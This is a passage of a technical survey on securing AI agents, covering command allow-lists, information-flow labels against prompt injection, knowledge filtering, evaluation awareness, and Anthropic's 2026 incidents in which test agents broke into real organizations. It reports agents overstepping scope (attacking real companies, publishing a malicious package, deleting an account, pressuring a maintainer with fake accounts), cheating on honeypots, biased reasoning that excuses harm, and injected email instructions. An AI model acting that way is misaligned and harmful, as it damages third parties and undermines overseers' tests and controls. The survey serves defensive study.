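Evidence about the burden command lists place on users is mostly anecdotal. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes writing more than 80 command patterns and spending a week adjusting them. The approval prompts continued, and the user replaced the patterns with a broad allowance. The work often involved chains of commands, such as one that changed folders, fetched new code and displayed the latest changes. Claude Code now checks each command in a chain separately, so the same list might cause a different number of prompts today.

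Even with a long allow-list, most tasks can still be interrupted. If a task takes 20 commands and each independently has a 95% chance of matching the list, the agent finishes without interruption only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Raising this to 90% requires a list that covers about 99.5% of commands. Broad entries make that coverage easier to reach. For example, a sample configuration in *Stop asking me* allows all Python commands and all uses of curl, a program that sends web requests. With those two entries, the agent can run Python programs it writes itself and send data to any server the network rules permit.

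## Tracking where information comes from and where it may go

An allow-list that approves a supplier's address permits any message to that supplier, whether it gives a harmless delivery date or leaks the company's budget. With information-flow control, permission also depends on what the agent has read. Software outside the model labels everything the agent reads, tracks which labels could have influenced each proposed action, and checks those labels before the action runs.

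### Labels and the check before each call

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data.

When an agent has read several things, the software cannot tell which of them shaped the model's next output, so it assumes that all of them did. The combined data is trusted only if every input is trusted, as in Biba's low-water mark policy. Its permitted readers are those who may read every input:

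readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, the software applies two policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. The confidentiality policy permits a message only if every recipient may read the data that influenced it.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to work on a budget that only she and her colleague Ben may see. The agent reads the budget file, then an email that a supplier, Cole, sent to Ana and Ben.

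| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) |
| The agent reads the budget file | (trusted, {Ana, Ben}) | (trusted, {Ana, Ben}) |
| The agent reads Cole's email | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Cole}) | (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) |

Cole's email contains hidden text telling the agent to send him the budget, and the agent tries to do so. The agent's message fails the integrity policy because the context is now untrusted, and it fails the confidentiality policy because Cole is not one of the permitted readers, {Ana, Ben}.

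Developers can require a message to pass both policies or accept one that passes either. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept either. The choice matters in two of the four possible cases:

| The agent has read | Recipient | Integrity | Confidentiality | If both are required | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Ben | Pass | Pass | Sent | Sent |
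| The file | Cole | Pass | Fail | Blocked | Sent |
| The file and the email | Ben | Fail | Pass | Blocked | Sent |
| The file and the email | Cole | Fail | Fail | Blocked | Blocked |

The looser rule lets the agent send Cole the budget if it has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues justify this kind of exception by assuming that such a release is intentional, because no attacker could have prompted it.

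The confidentiality policy alone would not stop prompt injection. Cole's text could still make the agent delete the budget file, which the policy would allow because deleting a file sends no information to anyone.

### A planner that never sees untrusted text

Simple label tracking makes agents much less useful, because a single outside email leaves the context untrusted for the rest of the task. Costa and colleagues added the checks to a basic GPT-4o agent and tested it without any attacks. It completed 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%.

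An older idea reduces this drawback. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models so that an assistant can act on a user's private data without obeying, for example, an email that tells it to delete all the user's messages. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The software stores outside text and the quarantined model's answers in named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

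If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model calls the email tool, and the software stores the emails in variable A.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarize A, and the software stores the summary in variable B.
3. The privileged model sends B to the colleague.

Hidden text in one of the emails might corrupt the summary or leave it empty, but it cannot add a fourth step.

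CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. According to Willison, it turns a request such as "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting" into a program in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step. The planning model writes the program without seeing the data the program will handle.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, restricts the planner less. It hides a value in a variable only if showing the value would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner may open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. The planner can also query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as a yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker who controls the email then has one bit of influence over the plan, and a policy can accept that bit while rejecting free text from the same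 email.

### Why this limit on reading also limits action

Keeping Cole's email from the planner prevents the harmful actions its text would have caused, even though limits on reading often leave an agent free to act. Ana and the quarantined model can both read the email, so hiding it from the planner protects the integrity of the plan rather than the secrecy of the email. The planner would have issued the same calls if Cole had written something entirely different. This property is noninterference, where the attacker is the party that must have no effect.

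Hidden text can also do harm without changing the plan. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent to fetch a company's invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent makes the requested payment, but the money goes to the attacker. A check on the payment call can prevent this, because the account number is labeled "untrusted" and the payment tool can require a trusted recipient.

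In experiments, FIDES stopped every attack with its checks on but let 21 through with them off, because the planner could then open a variable, read the attacker's text and carry on. A stricter version that never let the planner open variables stopped every attack even without the checks, but it completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the type of work. The checks therefore let the planner read some untrusted text safely.

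*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested the checks more directly. In its system, Elba, agents write programs in Haskell, and an existing Haskell library tracks the labels. A sub-agent that reads untrusted text keeps its tools, but the sub-agent's label determines which calls succeed. The two-model pattern is then just one way to use labels.

Zhou and colleagues found that the recent models they tried resisted all 105 attacks in a standard set of Slack tasks even without checks, so those attacks could not show whether the checks worked. They therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's task with any text it received that contained an attack. Without checks, up to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With checks, none of the 2,940 runs led to a real violation. This is good evidence that the checks themselves prevented violations,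 since the sub-agents' only instructions were the attacker's text.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic agent, against which 152 attacks succeeded. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks for CaMeL in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*.

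SPA fixes the whole plan before any tool runs. Its software follows the labels through every step and branch of the plan, and rejects the plan if a tool call would break a policy. The software also stores results with their labels, so Acme's account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday.

| System and test | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
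|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all four task types, GPT-4o | 21 | 0 | 50–65% | 41–59% |
| CaMeL, banking only, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| SPA, all four task types, GPT-5.4 nano | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 | 53% | 29% |

The tests used different models and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the runs.

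CaMeL and SPA stopped almost every attack before the checks had any effect. Garby and colleagues explain why for the banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. Zero successful attacks is therefore little evidence of how well the checks work.

All four successful attacks on SPA came from a single banking task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The same task produced two successful attacks on CaMeL, one of them with another model. CaMeL's planner had written a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool to use without changing the plan.

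The zero for FIDES also depends on unusually accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and a wrong "trusted" label lets an attack pass every check.

In most of the lost tasks, the user wants the agent to act on outside data, for example to pay a bill. With checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of plans because of their labels.

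### Labels for shell commands

Labels, like allow-lists, are hard to apply to shell commands because the text of a command may not show which files it will open. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors what each command does as it runs.

Flowsh records every file that a command opens and every server it contacts, and combines their labels with the label of the agent's context. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only after a check. Because a network request can't be undone, a proxy checks each one before it leaves. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so an untrusted download is still untrusted in a later session.

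Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks with GPT-6.2 Sol. They let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as the attack text reached the model, so the model's resistance could not affect the result. With nobody to approve blocked actions, none of 40 attacks on Flowsh succeeded. In a sandbox that allowed everything, all 51 attacks succeeded, and in a sandbox with settings modeled on Claude Code's, 3 of 39 did.

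Without approvals, Flowsh completed 59% of task runs, compared with 94% for the permissive sandbox. It completed all 18 runs that needed only trusted data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data. When an approver could permit blocked actions, completion rose to 88%, with 1.2 requests per completed task. Asking about every action that the permissive sandbox could not guarantee to be safe took 6.7 requests per task. However, the simulated approver made no mistakes, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information Flowsh gives helps real users decide correctly.

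### Planning around the checks

Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of approvals by changing how the agent plans. Their agent, Prudentia, uses FIDES for enforcement but also gives the planner the policies and its context's label. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner has to justify doing so and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which means relabeling it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. But a mistaken endorsement lets all ten actions through.

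On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed a similar share of tasks to FIDES but needed about half as many approvals over the whole benchmark (19 instead of 37).

The team also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated websites. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals, while attacks diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases. These tasks suit the method because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what other users wrote.

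### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee they call explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent passes along, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent opens a shared calendar only if a private file mentions a takeover. Anyone who can see the calendar's access log can then learn about the takeover, even though the agent copied nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because noninterference would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

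Garby and colleagues object that the gap is widest where programs treat data as instructions, as agents do, and that leaks through such choices can be made efficient. They also argue that the relaxations in FIDES are hard to audit, because when the system lets a yes-or-no answer through, a reviewer of that run cannot tell whether the release was harmless or a leak.

They found leaks in CaMeL as well. If a program is written to send an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL blocks it because the decision depends on a secret. But CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to the variable. A program can start with a public variable "rich" set to true and change it to false if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, "rich" keeps its public label, and an email that depends on it goes out, revealing that the balance is high.

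Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Programs in it can start, copy and clear conversations with a model, and every value and conversation carries a label. Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent runs. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, and the proofs apply to the software that actually calls the model.

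The theorem has to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently, and for runs that a check stops before they finish. Take two starting states that differ only in data hidden from an observer. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each result that the observer could see, and let d₀ and d₁ be the chances that the program never finishes. Then

½ · Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2, summing over all visible results q

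If the program always finishes, the right side is zero, so the hidden data makes no difference to what the observer sees. If the program fails to finish in 2% of runs from either state, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 0.02 on this measure.

LLMbda programs can also endorse untrusted data. A further theorem shows that endorsement cannot leak secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses, but it does weaken the protection of the agent's actions. Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda that decides what to endorse while writing its plan, before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with checks on. Two of 432 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the check blocks both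 this attack and the user's legitimate request.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, and only outside data may be hostile. They exclude malicious instructions in tool descriptions, invented facts and misread tasks. SPA likewise excludes alignment failures that arise independently of information flow.

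The guarantee therefore covers actions that an attacker's text would have caused, but not harmful actions that the planner chooses itself and the policy permits. If Ana's agent has read only her request and the budget file, its context is trusted, and the integrity policy lets it delete the file on its own initiative. Under the looser rule for messages, it can also send the budget to Cole. Claude Code's deletion of the DataTalks.Club database would also have passed an integrity check if the labels had marked the user's files as trusted.

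A mild version of this happened in the FIDES tests. A user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious without opening the transaction's description, then changed the password. Every label complied with the policy, so the check did not block the change.

The checks still prevent an untrustworthy planner from making calls that the policy forbids, as long as its plan endorses nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should rely on this kind of enforcement and treat the model as untrusted, so that the limits hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims.

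To protect against the planner as well, developers have to remove the permissions an agent gets from having a trusted context. Kim and colleagues note that Flowsh could drop its rule that lets private data go anywhere if the agent has read only trusted data. The budget could then go only to Ana and Ben unless a person approved an exception. Kim and colleagues expect this change to require more approvals and leave agents completing fewer tasks on their own, but they did not measure either effect.

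Even a stricter policy covers only the actions its authors thought to restrict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user and the developer intended.

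## What the agent knows about the world and about its own situation

Information-flow labels control what reaches a model while it works. Developers can also limit what a model already knows by removing dangerous material during training, and they can hide facts about its situation, such as whether it is in a test. Sometimes they unknowingly tell it something false about its surroundings. In 2026, a false statement of this kind preceded four break-ins by Anthropic's test agents. Follow-up experiments measured how much the models' stated beliefs about their situation affected what they did.

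### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some harmful tasks require rare knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers have two main ways to keep that knowledge out of a model. Data filtering removes documents on the subject before training. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops producing the information.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. A multi-stage filter removed text related to biological threats from their training data. The resulting models knew little about the subject and showed no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected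 only after training, whose safeguards often fail within a few dozen steps.

Unlearning gives weaker assurance, because a model that fails a quiz after unlearning may still have the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

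Even a model whose training data was thoroughly filtered can use dangerous facts that someone gives it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering leaves the model's general ability to read and reason intact, so an agent with web access can look up what its training left out. A safety case that relies on filtering must therefore also show that the agent cannot find the material while it works, which depends on the sandbox and the allow-list. Without that evidence, filtering can be assumed to hinder mainly people who lack the information and have no clear idea where to get it.

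Filtering also does little to prevent harm that requires only common knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that broke into real organizations during testing by using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. A filter that removed only advanced hacking methods would have left the agents able to do this, and one that also removed the basic techniques would remove much of what a system administrator needs to know.

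### Keeping a model unaware of a test

Behavioral tests also depend on limiting what the agent knows. If an agent can tell that it is in a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the results would then overstate its safety. Testers therefore try to keep it from knowing that it is being tested. This confidentiality control protects the evidence for a behavioral claim but does not itself prevent harmful actions.

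Testers now find it hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up, which may differ from how often it changed the model's behavior. In the worst case, though, the model's suspicion would greatly weaken a clean test result. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehavior, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. If every run is informative, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior is about 0.3%. If those 960 runs reveal nothing about ordinary use, the bound from the remaining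 40 is about 7%, assuming the model had no unstated suspicion in them.

A direct way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short study that its author calls very tentative, did this with a "honeypot", a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a first line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

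This comparison resembles a noninterference test in which the secret is the fact of being tested. Fable 5.1 nearly passed, since the line barely affected its actions, but it cheated in more than half of its runs with or without the line. If an agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, testers no longer need to conceal the test from it, but the agent may still behave badly.

Fable 5.2's results also varied with the kind of task. It cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable scoring, and peralice judges that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. It may cheat less on honeypots partly because it is good at recognizing them.

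In a related measure that Anthropic publishes, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can adjust the audit results for the effect of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on alignment tests to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and it lists among its limitations the chance that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

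In peralice's experiment, a model behaved better when it had reason to think it was being tested. In a hacking exercise, the same belief can make behavior worse, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may treat a real company as a practice target.

### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

In 2026, four Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

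Anthropic began searching for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the agent did | How the run ended |
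|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The agent cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address, and the command for quitting did not work | Entered an outside party's machine with a password it found, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent could not find the flag on the practice system | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
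| Mythos 5 | The agent chose a plan that required publishing software on a public site | Published a malicious package, then used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner to enter that company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The agent recognized that the company was real and stopped |

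Mythos 5 had read that employees of the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. At action 81 of 1,881, it noted that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided that the site was probably simulated. According to the July post, it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the site's genuine security certificates, and it took the 2026 date on the systems, which was correct, as proof of a staged environment.

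The agent needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number. After more than a thousand actions, it had registered through a disposable email service and published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners. The agent thought the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

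Like the well-meaning agent in the earlier two-case example, Mythos 5 may have been unable to tell real targets from simulated ones because of the false statement about internet access. But if that was the whole cause, correcting its belief should have stopped the attack.

### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers cut the recorded run at a chosen action, edited what the agent had just read, and let the agent continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated the website and tool responses, and a grading model recorded whether the agent still took the harmful action.

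The researchers started replays at action 58, when the agent was exploring its connection and had done no harm, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. They compared the original text with versions that contained signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one. Each replay ran for five turns.

At action 67, signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, raising the share of replays in which it did so from about 11% to 88%. But it took out-of-scope actions in about 45% of replays, whichever version of the evidence it read. At action 58, it took such actions in 74% to 89% of replays, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one replay, the model wrote that the package site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

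An unambiguous statement had a much larger effect. When researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

These results fit an agent that stops only when it is almost certain it is doing harm. An agent that continues when it thinks the target is as likely to be real as not must care less about harming a real company than about winning. Better information helps with such an agent only if it amounts to proof. The experiment does not show what probability Mythos 5 assigned to the target being real, but the model kept taking out-of-scope actions at the same rate even when it acknowledged in nearly every replay that the target might be real.

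A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came right before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. The share fell to 55% when the model took one turn after the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a "momentum effect" also shaped how the model read new evidence, and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

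Mythos 5 could recognize evidence of a real system when shown it in isolation. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be such evidence. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions.

The model's answers also changed during the run. Researchers paused it at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250. It admitted possible harm more often when told that operators would not read the answer (27%, compared with 13%). When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions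 in 7%.

### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, which Mythos 5 had denied. It wrote that the website had real users, and when researchers asked, it identified the company as real in 89% of answers. But in 75% of answers, it also said it had permission to access the system, reasoning that the site was reachable from the exercise and shared the fictional company's name. When researchers then asked who had granted the permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

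The replays changed what Opus 4.7 read about the company and about its permission:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
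| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made little difference, because the model already accepted that it was. But without the added notices, permission came up in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

After losing its target, the internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. A fresh copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, but the model in the original run had interpreted only 31% of it that way. When researchers later asked the model whether it had been biased, it conceded in every answer, at least partly, that it had.

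The research model stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never stopped when the company name was made up, and it stopped every time when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

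If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If the model's decisions are strongly correlated, some runs could continue indefinitely.

The research model was much more likely to stop when it had an approved way to do so. In one experiment, the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. When replayed from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, and a working quit command might have prevented its attack. In its reasoning, it never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned whether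 it had authorization.

### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' mistaken beliefs. Its July post described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had followed instructions in an environment that Anthropic had described wrongly. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves to this explanation, and the September assessment supported both with the resampling results. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

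The revision affects what a developer would have to prove before running such tests again. If a false statement in the prompt was the only cause, an accurate prompt would prevent a repeat. But if the models are reckless, an accurately informed agent may still do harm, so the developer also needs evidence about how the agent behaves when it knows the truth or is unsure of it.

A separate incident makes the first explanation less convincing on its own. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberately on. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

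*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from several companies showed similar results.

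Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Much of the training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure of its surroundings may be inclined to assume it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly recognized a website or application as fake and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive acts.

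Anthropic had also left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Early versions of these exercises seemed to make the model lazy, and employees preferred the model trained without them. A version of the model trained with a wider set of such exercises later averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

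The evidence from the replays has several weaknesses. Each replay keeps the earlier part of the run, so the model may be continuing an existing pattern. The invented tool responses may not resemble the original ones. Grading models classified most of the results, and the researchers could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as 11% versus 88%, than in any single rate.

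Attempts to read the models' internal activity gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, a tool that describes internal activity in words produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's descriptions can also include false details. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

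Newer models did better in most of Anthropic's follow-up tests. In replays that started from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23%. In replays of the research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the neighboring machines, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time.

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

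In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it had written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake, and it was right. The exercises therefore cannot show whether the model does harm only where nobody can get hurt, or would also do harm on the real internet after wrongly concluding that it was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

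### Stating boundaries as instructions

Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can become false without anyone noticing, as it did in Irregular's exercises. The agent then has a reason to dismiss whatever it finds online, and the claim doesn't forbid it from using the internet. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

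The resampling experiments did not compare these two wordings directly. The nearest evidence is that a note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely and a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays. But the reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. An instruction in the first prompt would have been about 1,400 actions old by the time Mythos 5 published its package. An instruction given at the start might keep more of its effect than one inserted after the agent has chosen a plan, because the agent could take it into account while planning.

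Along with the rule, Anthropic requires testers to name the permitted targets and actions, verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is configured correctly, and confirm that each task has a solution. The last check matters because three of the four incidents began after an agent lost its target or failed to find the flag there. Testers should also run a monitor that is given the scope and can end the exercise.

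In a safety case, an instruction in the prompt is a behavioral control that works only if the model follows it. After its own incident, AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Cutting off internet access would have met that requirement in Anthropic's four incidents, and Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

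## Refusals, monitors and human approval

Because a model may ignore its instructions, developers add other checks on what an agent does. A classifier can block a tool call, a person can refuse to approve it, and a reviewer can find it in the record afterwards. Unlike a sandbox rule, these checks depend on a judgment about each case, which is sometimes wrong. A safety case that relies on such a check has to state how often it fails and on what kinds of action.

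### Four points in the loop

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse when they assemble software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Four safeguards could act on such a deletion:

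| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | While the model decides what to do | The model leaves the file alone |
| Classifier | After the model proposes the command, before it runs | The software blocks the command |
| Human approval | At the same point | A person rejects the command |
| Later review | After the command has run | A reviewer finds the deletion and arranges a repair |

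Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these safeguards and replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

1. A probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the software adds a warning before the model reads it.
2. The model proposes an action, or declines to.
3. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as searching for a file.
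4. A classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to block any other action. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

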